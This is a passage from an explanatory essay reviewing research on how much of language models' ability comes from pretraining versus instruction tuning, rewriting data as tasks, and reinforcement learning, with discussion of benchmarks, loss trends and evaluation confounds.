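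Lin's team compared base and tuned models by taking a tuned model's answer and checking, at each position, which token the base model would have picked next. The two models picked the same token at more than three-quarters of positions. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as transitional phrases and safety disclaimers.

This comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because the base model sees everything the tuned model has written up to that point. Once an answer has begun "I'm sorry, but", almost any model will continue with a refusal. A few tokens can therefore determine the content of the hundreds that follow, but the comparison counts every token equally.

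The three examples in URIAL's prompt are also instruction data, even though they don't change the model's weights. URIAL shows that a base model needs very little instruction data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related objection that LIMA and URIAL show shallow methods can align a model to some degree, but don't show how much of alignment is shallow.

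Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tuned base models on LIMA's responses alone, without the requests, and the models still followed instructions. In head-to-head comparisons with models tuned on both requests and responses, the response-only models won about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good, while untuned base models won less than 5%. Hewitt's team took this to mean that a base model already has some way of matching responses to requests and only needs to learn what a desirable response looks like.

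They then questioned even that last step by tuning models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles or solving maths word problems. A model trained only on poems still answered unrelated requests normally, for example by giving a recipe when asked for one. In a final experiment, the researchers left the base model untuned and combined its predictions with three handwritten rules, which gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, the model followed instructions to some extent.

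In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) cut random web passages in half, had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 complete the first halves, and trained other models to produce these completions. The data contain no requests, but Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models all became better at following instructions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct achieved the best result. After this training, it performed comparably to its successor, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

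This experiment supports the view less than Hewitt's does. Its best result came from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on instructions and preferences, so that result isn't about base models. The completions also came from models that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, and they probably carried over some habits from that tuning. A cleaner experiment would use the original second halves of the web passages, but that would just be more pretraining.

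In all these experiments, the base model that learned to follow instructions from almost nothing may already have seen plenty of instructions in pretraining. Meta drew 2% of LLaMA's pretraining mixture from Stack Exchange, so LIMA's base model had trained on questions and answers from the same site that supplied 400 of LIMA's tuning examples. Recent models have trained on far more instruction data. Olmo 3's base model had trained on 6.1 billion tokens of it before post-training, roughly 8,000 times the size of LIMA's set. If a LIMA-style experiment succeeded on such a model, it would show that current pretraining is enough, but partly because that pretraining includes instruction data.

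Comparing base and tuned models can also overstate what tuning adds. A base model may give a wrong answer because it is imitating a document that contains one, as in Chan and colleagues' textbook example. Its score then understates the knowledge it has learned, and tuning seems to add knowledge when it has only changed which kind of document the model continues. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks an ability, and a high score may be partly due to instructions in its training data.

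### Copying a stronger model's answers

In early 2023, many developers tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, thinking this was a cheap way to catch up with it. The results looked impressive. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how far this works by tuning models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

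Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and neat structure but still got things wrong. Adding more imitation data didn't help much and lowered scores on some tests, while starting from a larger base model did help.

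Gudibande and colleagues provide better evidence for this view than LIMA does, because they varied the base model as well as the tuning data. They concluded that a company can protect its lead by pretraining a strong base model. If two companies have equally good base models, though, one can easily copy the style of the other's model without paying for expensive tuning data.

A larger base model differs from a small one in more than its training text, so the experiment shows that the base model matters, but not how much of the effect comes from the text. Tuning a small model on answers full of facts it hasn't learned may also encourage it to make things up, so some of the inaccuracy may have come from the tuning.

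The study also casts doubt on LIMA, because it shows that crowd workers can overlook clear differences in accuracy when they like an answer's style. Zhou and colleagues also relied on crowd workers, and they had trained their model to write in a uniform, helpful style. Their judges agreed with one another 82% of the time, but people who share a taste for well-organised answers will agree even if none of them has checked the facts. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 therefore can't show that LIMA knew nearly as much as GPT-4, and using it that way would be the mistake that Gudibande's team warned about.

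The same objection applies to the opposing view, of course. Judges' ratings were also the main evidence for InstructGPT.

### The pretraining-loss record of 2026

Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since LIMA and the imitation study appeared in 2023, but the case for pretraining gained a prominent new supporter in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI may seem to rest on many different techniques, but these are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

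On this account, pretraining sets a ceiling on what a model can do, and everything afterwards determines how close the model gets to it.

Pachocki supported the argument with figures that laboratories rarely publish, the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. The measure, log-perplexity, is the same average as the pretraining loss $L_d$, taken over text that OpenAI had kept out of training. If the loss is $L$, then $e^{-L}$ gives the typical probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The news digest overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), lists these values, to which the last column adds the conversion:

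| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so these small differences can reflect large improvements on the hard tokens.

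METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and under six months at the new one. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of about four to ten times.

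These figures show that pretraining is still improving quickly, which many people had doubted. They give much weaker support to the claim that pretraining explains most of what models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Models improved greatly over those years, and Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

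Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

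When OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026, broad capability indexes showed no matching acceleration, according to Techkoll. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written-out reasoning, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

The best attempt to put a number on the split comes from open models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post of November 2026, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the base model behind each one. Ivanov then fitted a straight-line formula:

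$$\text{capability} = a + b\cdot(\text{base model's loss}) + c\cdot(\text{release date})$$

Capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The coefficient $c$ shows how much models improve each year when the loss of the base model stays the same. It came out at 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so

$$\frac{6.9}{13.3} \approx 52\%$$

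The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress in open models therefore came from something the base model's loss doesn't capture, which would include better post-training and longer reasoning. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for closed models. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, unless the base models had these abilities all along and later methods brought them out, as supporters of the ceiling argue. Nobody can observe the ceiling directly, so sceptics and supporters can disagree about whether any gain after pretraining is a new ability or one the base model already had.

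Loss is also a poor guide to the quality of a finished assistant. While tuning LIMA, Zhou's team noticed that its loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers went up as its responses got better, so they chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts kept separate from the training and test sets.

### Broad text and encyclopaedias

OpenAI measured loss on code from its private codebase. A falling loss shows that the models predict OpenAI's code better, but it doesn't measure how much better they know history or medicine. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train on more code, which could exaggerate the trend. Ivanov's result partly answers this objection because it was about the same for loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other data, though none of these measures tests factual recall.

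*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that more code in pretraining could harm models' performance on tasks that need factual knowledge. A developer could therefore do better on OpenAI's measure with a model that is worse at answering questions about facts in Wikipedia.

The older experiments have the same limitation. Wikipedia made up 4.5% of LLaMA's pretraining mixture, and LIMA's success depended on the whole mixture, including web pages, books, code and forum posts. The imitation models improved when they started from a larger base model, but that model's pretraining data didn't contain more encyclopaedia text. These results are good evidence for broad pretraining but provide little evidence about encyclopaedias in particular. Testing the effect of encyclopaedias would require pretraining two models that differ only in whether the mixture included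 Wikipedia, giving both the same tuning, and comparing how accurately they answer factual questions.

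## The view that factual text should be rewritten as tasks

Some researchers think developers don't have to choose between instruction data and pretraining text, though supporters of each treat the two as competing for a place in training. Developers can instead take facts from documents and rewrite them in the form of requests people actually send. For example, the *Oppenheimer* article names the film's editor, so a developer can turn that sentence into a question and answer and train on the pair. If this worked for a whole pretraining corpus, a model would learn its facts and its habit of answering from the same tokens.

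People can't write questions about billions of web pages, but language models can.

### Adding questions to web pages

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B to write request-response pairs about a passage, using existing datasets whose tasks depend on a passage, such as SQuAD. They then ran this model over 40 million of the 200 million web texts in their corpus. It wrote about five pairs for each text, or 200 million pairs and 10 billion tokens in total. They kept each text in the corpus, attached its pairs, and trained new models on both by ordinary next-token prediction.

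A model with 500 million weights, trained this way on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.6 on a set of general benchmarks. Pythia-1B, an open model twice its size trained on three times as many tokens, averaged 47.1. The gains over an ordinary model of the same size and token count were smaller and less consistent. Scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 50.3 to 54.8. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed at about 25, the level expected from guessing.

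The team also continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on biomedical abstracts and on financial news, mixed with general instructions in both cases:

| Further training of Llama-3-8B | Biomedical average | Finance average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| Plain domain text and general instructions | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| General instructions only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| Domain text with added pairs, and general instructions | 61.3 | 74.7 |
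| (Llama-3-70B, no further training) | 63.9 | 71.9 |

Training on the plain abstracts and news stories doesn't seem to have improved scores on these tests until the team added questions to the texts. However, many of the tests reward doing a task, such as judging the sentiment of a headline, more than recalling a fact. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, which depend heavily on stored knowledge, the original model scored 40.6. Its score fell to 35.5 after training on the plain abstracts and to 38.0 after training on the abstracts with questions.

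The generated answers also contained many mistakes. GPT-4 checked a sample and judged 77.5% of the general responses accurate, 86.2% of the biomedical ones and 69.8% of the financial ones.

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) applied rewriting on a much larger scale. They had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite badly written web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The model also turned well-written pages into Wikipedia-style prose, question-answer pairs, condensed passages, and lists of facts. The dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. About 709 billion tokens imitate Wikipedia's style, some 280 times as many as the Wikipedia text in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. NVIDIA used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, while the facts came from ordinary web pages.

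The measured benefit was modest. The team trained pairs of 8-billion-weight models on a trillion tokens each. Rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that such drops may come from misinformation introduced by the rewriting, and they didn't check the new text for accuracy. Replacing four of the eight repetitions of the high-quality pages with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7.

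### How FineInstructions turns a document into requests

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) go furthest in *FineInstructions*, dropping the original documents and pretraining a model from scratch only on requests and answers. One of their example documents is a 2011 article in *Family Practice Management* about writing better medical notes. It criticizes doctors' notes for seldom explaining a diagnosis, then sets out what a note on a confirmed diagnosis should include.

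The team collected about 21.5 million queries, mostly from Stack Exchange and Reddit, but also including three million search-engine questions and over a million messages to chatbots. They removed harmful queries and any that overlapped with common benchmarks. A small model then replaced the specific parts of each remaining query with a description of what could go there, as in "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" This produced about 18 million templates, each with a short description of the kind of document that could answer it.

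An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which lets a program compare texts by meaning. The team trained one to give a document an embedding similar to those of the templates it could fill and answer. A long article covers several subjects, so the model makes one embedding for the whole text and five more for successive regions of it. The article on medical notes matched a template from someone who wanted guidelines for writing some type of document. When many templates fit, the program samples among them so that long, detailed requests appear about as often as they do in real chatbot conversations.

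A model with 3 billion weights fills in the blanks and finds the answer in the document. In this example, the completed request is for guidelines on writing a medical note. The answer opens with a new sentence, "To write a medical note, consider the following guidelines", and then copies the article's explanation. The team required at least 80% of each answer to come from the source. To save computation, the model writes only the first and last words of a copied passage, and a program pastes in the rest.

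A separate judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5 for how well the answer addressed the request without padding, and the team kept only pairs scoring 4 or 5. From these, it randomly selected pairs for each document totaling no more tokens than the document itself, which left about three pairs per document.

The result isn't always natural. The full request is for a note that lets a physician "review the work of the clinical investigation of a medical issue", a phrase no doctor would write. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that complicated templates are hard to match and fill.

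The 80% rule stops the writing model from inventing much, but an answer is still only as good as its source. In another example, the answer to a question about the effects of diabetes comes from a mailing-list argument about flossing and keeps the original spelling mistakes.

The larger of the two corpora in FineInstructions yielded about 1.08 billion pairs from 4.3 million templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of the pairs. About half came from search-engine questions, 27% from Reddit, and roughly 15% from chatbot logs. Only about 6% asked the model to do something, such as write a critique, rather than provide information. The "user requests" are therefore mostly short factual questions, whereas more than half of the requests from OpenAI's customers were for writing or brainstorming.

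### The comparison at equal token counts

Patel's team pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same documents, using the same number of tokens for each version. They trained on one corpus of about 23 billion tokens for four passes and another of about 300 billion for one pass. They compared their method with Cheng's added pairs, Su's full mixture of rewritten text, Su's question-answer pairs alone, and plain rephrasing.

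| Corpus and form of the data | MixEval (% correct) | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | How often FineInstructions won against it on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23B: original documents | 17.8 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| 23B: documents with Cheng's pairs | 19.8 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| 23B: FineInstructions | 31.7 | 2.8 | – |
| 300B: original documents | 24.0 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| 300B: rephrased documents | 22.8 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
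| 300B: question-answer pairs | 27.1 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| 300B: Su's full mixture | 24.5 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| 300B: FineInstructions | 33.0 | 3.9 | – |

MixEval takes questions from existing benchmarks and has a language model grade the responses against reference answers. The other two tests, MT-Bench-101 and AlpacaEval, use open-ended requests. A model grades each response on its own in MT-Bench-101 and picks the better of two in AlpacaEval.

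FineInstructions did best in every comparison in the table, even though its data was made from the same documents. On the harder version of MixEval, its lead over the original documents shrank to about five points on each corpus.

On the 300-billion-token corpus, nearly two-thirds of the overall gain on MixEval came from DROP, which rose from 13.6 to 38.0, and MMLU, which rose from 28.0 to 45.2. DROP supplies the passage that contains the answer, so a model can improve on it without learning any new facts. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that makes up a third of MixEval, rose only from 20.4 to 20.9, and the plain question-answer data did better at 23.0. On the smaller corpus, TriviaQA rose from 3.2 to 13.2. Rewriting may therefore help a model pick up facts when text is scarce, and help much less when there is plenty of it.

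The results for other model sizes support the same conclusion. A FineInstructions model with 300 million weights scored 31.9 on MixEval, close to the 33.0 of an ordinary model with 7 billion. The smaller model probably contained much less knowledge, so a large part of the score probably depends on the ability to respond to questions, which the ordinary model had never been trained to do.

At 7 billion weights, the FineInstructions model still outscored the ordinary model on MixEval, 42.6 to 33.0. But it scored slightly lower on MT-Bench-101, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 59%.

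The judging step accounted for much of the advantage on AlpacaEval. Without it, the 1.8-billion-weight model's win rate against ordinary pretraining on the larger corpus was 54.9% instead of 63.6%. The judge's scores are very similar to preference data, so some of the advantage comes from a third source, in addition to the documents and the requests.

### Training on the test task

All three benchmarks present a request and grade the response, and FineInstructions models are trained on requests and responses throughout. Patel and colleagues reply that the rival synthetic methods also turn documents into questions and responses, so the gains over those methods must come from the design of the pipeline. This reply is only partly convincing, because rephrased documents aren't questions and many of the rival pairs, such as one with the question "What club does Helen like?", make sense only beside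 their document. FineInstructions matches the form of the tests more closely than the other methods compared.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe the general problem that training on the test task makes scores hard to compare. Training on the test task means using knowledge of how a test works to choose training data, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to pretraining. This isn't cheating, unlike training on the test's own questions.

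They evaluated 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To compare older and newer models, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the compute at which models begin to beat guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report putting instruction data into pretraining, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute, estimated at about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

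The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests (30 million tokens), and for GSM8K, about 200 million tokens of maths problems. The newer models' advantage shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained a lot and newer ones gained little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

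Changing the format of the questions also showed that newer models were better at multiple choice, but didn't necessarily know more. On ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method shows a model no list of options and takes whichever answer the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant advantage with this method. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models had a large advantage, and when the team removed the options from MMLU, their advantage on that benchmark disappeared.

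The remedy is to give all models the same practice before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude did better and the organisers let everyone train at altitude. The correction takes a fair amount of fine-tuning, and suitable practice data may not exist for every task.

FineInstructions needs a test of this kind because Patel's team compared models straight after pretraining, whereas developers normally tune a model before anyone uses it. If tuning on 30 million tokens can teach a model the multiple-choice format, a developer has little reason to rewrite 300 billion tokens just to teach it. Rewriting has to provide something that brief tuning can't, such as better recall of the facts in the documents.

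For their one comparison of tuned models, Cheng and colleagues tuned their 500-million-weight models on the Flan Collection. The one pretrained with added pairs soon scored higher on MMLU than the ordinary one. This is some evidence that the benefit remains when both models get the same tuning, but it comes from very small models and a multiple-choice test.

### What rewriting gives up

A model trained only on requests and answers is probably worse at predicting ordinary text. Patel and colleagues concede this, and they neither optimised for perplexity nor reported it. They argue that people want useful responses, for which predicting documents is only a proxy.

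There is still reason to worry about the loss. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. This raised the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A base model's perplexity before the fine-tuning also predicted how well it did afterwards. If that holds for models pretrained on rewritten text, FineInstructions would put a model ahead before fine-tuning but behind after it. It may not hold, since none of the 61 models had learned from requests and answers alone.

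Patel's pipeline also depends on larger models. A 70-billion-weight Llama model, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, wrote the examples that taught the smaller models to make templates and fill them in. Patel and colleagues respond that most of the text in each response comes from a human-written page, and that the small models mainly rearrange it. That is a good answer about the source of the facts, but the larger model also taught the pipeline which part of a page answers which request, which is the information that supporters of instruction data say articles lack. The equal token counts also leave out the computing spent on rewriting, although a developer can rewrite a corpus once and reuse it.

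The remaining doubt is whether the advantage holds at larger scale. The largest FineInstructions model has 7 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's model of that size trained on about 20 times as many. An ordinary corpus that large is more likely to contain each fact in several wordings, along with people's questions and answers about it. The flat TriviaQA score on the larger corpus suggests that the advantage in recall could already be gone at 300 billion tokens.

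### Instruction data in current pretraining mixtures

Developers have adopted a milder form of the idea, mixing task data with ordinary documents, but they differ on when to add it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues held it back until mid-training, partly to avoid the kind of distortion that Dominguez-Olmedo's team measured. OLMo 2 had followed a similar plan. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model has trained on, OLMo 2's mid-training pool included 17 billion tokens of FLAN instruction data. That is nearly three times the instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture.

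NVIDIA adds instruction data during pretraining itself. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists synthetic instruction data for general, scientific and coding tasks among the 13 categories of its pretraining mixture. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has the same three groups, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) groups reasoning datasets with them. All of these mixtures also include Wikipedia. For the two Nano models, NVIDIA cites it as an example of the high-quality data that dominates the later phases of pretraining.

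NVIDIA has released a large set of this material, so other developers can use it too. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on this set to improve its reasoning and instruction following. Chinese models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families generated much of the data, and their licence terms apply to any model that a developer trains on it and then distributes.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion weights pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, shows how deliberate the practice has become. The company took the training questions, but not the test questions, from many public benchmarks and had models write new questions of the same kinds. In a trial on 100 billion tokens, adding these raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 64.8 to 66.6. Maths scores hardly changed.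 NVIDIA says it designed the data to build abilities that carry over between tasks. But this is also a clear case of training on the test task, and the published scores don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Web text, some of it synthetic, is still the largest part of Ultra's pretraining mixture, at about 49% in the first phase and 38% in the second.

Another of NVIDIA's trials comes closest to testing the third view on Wikipedia. The team extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a model turn each into a short-answer or multiple-choice question. They added these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run for a smaller Nemotron model. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 40.24 to 50.16. The model's pretraining mixture already contained Wikipedia, so restating the articles as questions seems to have helped in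 a way that the articles alone had not. But NVIDIA had converted SimpleQA to multiple choice to make it easier to grade, so some of the gain may come from practice at multiple choice. Running the test again without the answer options would help show how much.

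## Whether tuning adds ability or brings out what is already there

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis take it as a sign that tuning adds very little that LIMA used only a thousand tuning examples and URIAL only three examples in a prompt. Critics reply that models keep improving on many tasks well past a thousand examples, which would be odd if tuning only taught style.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) made this reply in detail in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They mostly used tests with right answers, whereas LIMA relied on judges' preferences. The researcher Nathan Lambert made the same objection in 2025, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

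### How scores rise with more tuning data

Raghavendra's team tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on one task at a time. They used sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping when the training data for a task ran out. The tasks were GSM8K maths problems, questions that take two steps to answer, coding, and following instructions. On all of them, the score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

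$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Each doubling of the data raises the score by about a tenth of its current value. The same model's coding curve is much flatter, with $b$ at 23.43. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 raises the coding score only from about 33 to 40, so the objection is much stronger for maths than for coding.

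The team had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake to find out what the extra examples changed. Formatting mistakes dropped with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept decreasing as the number of examples grew to the full training set. So a model tuned on 100 examples seems to have learned the task because its answers are laid out correctly, but many are still wrong.

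The team also tuned the same Llama-3 model on LIMA's thousand examples and compared it with a version tuned on a thousand GSM8K problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%. This is a clear example of what Gudibande and colleagues had warned about, that judges can overlook accuracy when they like the style.

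Still, a rising curve doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, because the model may need thousands of examples before it reliably uses a method it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that base models that started out better at a task stayed better at every amount of tuning data, so tuning didn't make up for weaker pretraining.

The team also tested the hypothesis's claim about knowledge, using 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3's training data ended. Each event came with a direct question, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. The team compared the base model with a version that had already been trained on two-step questions about older facts. They gave both models the new facts, either by training them on the direct questions and answers or by putting the event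 in the prompt.

| Accuracy on two-step questions | Base model | Practised model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new facts | 12% | 27% |
| After training on the new facts | 37% | 55% |
| With the event in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that practice at reasoning helps a model take in new knowledge. The table supports this when the fact is in the prompt, where the practised model gained 44 points and the base model 22. When the models had to learn the facts by training, the practised model gained only slightly more, 28 points against 25. Tuning did put new facts into the weights of both models, so knowledge can't come entirely from pretraining. Both models still made up details of the events.

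### Measuring how much a program has to add

Counting examples can't settle the argument because the two sides have different scores in mind. A few examples may be enough for a decent score but far too few for the best one. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues address this by asking how long a computer program must be to reach a given score.

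They define a task $T$ as a range of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program $P$ that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

If the program can use a trained model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its own length, the complexity becomes

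$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The first quantity minus the second is the information that the model contains about the task at that score. To solve 90% of school maths problems, for example, a program with no model to call on would need to handle English, plan solutions and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a good model available, the program might only have to supply a prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks are complex without the pretrained model and simple with it. No natural cut-off separates short programs from long ones, so the team plotted the best score it could reach at each length.

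The programs took three forms, each based on an existing argument for the hypothesis. Some contain a prompt, as URIAL does. Others contain a few training examples and tune the model on them before answering, as in LIMA. The rest contain a finished adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The model itself is used to compress the prompts and examples. A token with probability $p$ under the model takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text that is already likely under the model adds almost nothing to the program's length. In general, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest.

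All the resulting figures are upper bounds. No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so the team could only measure the working programs they built, and a shorter one may always exist. They also had no good way to estimate a task's complexity without a model, so they could not measure how much information a model contains.

A short program can also take a lot of tuning data to produce, and a developer has to pay for that data. The team trained its maths adapters on 395,000 examples, but only the finished adapter counts towards the program's length.

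### What the measurements found

Before any adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the larger Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. If this program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, then about 460 of its bytes were the Python script and only about 80 were the prompt. The study mostly used checkpoints from before mid-training, so the instruction data that the Olmo team added at that stage probably doesn't explain the gain.

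A 151-kilobyte program raised the same model's score to 78.4%, and much longer programs did hardly any better. The first few hundred bytes added more than 40 points, and the next 150 kilobytes added about six. These results fit both LIMA and Raghavendra's curves.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. The best score any of their programs could get from the smaller Olmo 3 on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. This comparison, which the InstructGPT study lacked, shows that tuning data achieve very little without pretraining.

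Reaching the pretrained model's best scores still took long programs, about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. On this account, post-training makes changes that the user would otherwise need a long program to make.

The results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, are harder to reconcile with the word "superficial". Its best GSM8K score after pretraining was 58.4%. Reaching that score took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, so the program had to replace all the weights. Post-training then raised the best reachable score to 82.8%. If post-training only brought out what was already there, some program should have been able to take the pretrained model to 82.8%. The team didn't find one, but its results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that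 none exists.

Some of the improvement in these before-and-after comparisons is probably practice for the tests, because the post-training data for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included material based on GSM8K and IFEval. If the pretrained checkpoints again came from before mid-training, mid-training also contributed to the improvement.

Other researchers have looked for superficiality inside the network. One group defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can do after retraining only its output layer, and found that maths needed more than that. Vergara-Browne's team replied that other short programs got much better scores, so the output layer is a poor boundary for what counts as superficial. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that instruction tuning changes the last layers most and the middle layers very little, yet they got better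 maths results by tuning only the middle ones.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

If a model never produces a correct solution to a problem during training, the checker has nothing to reward. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning to make rare successes common without enabling the model to solve problems it never solved before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

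$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

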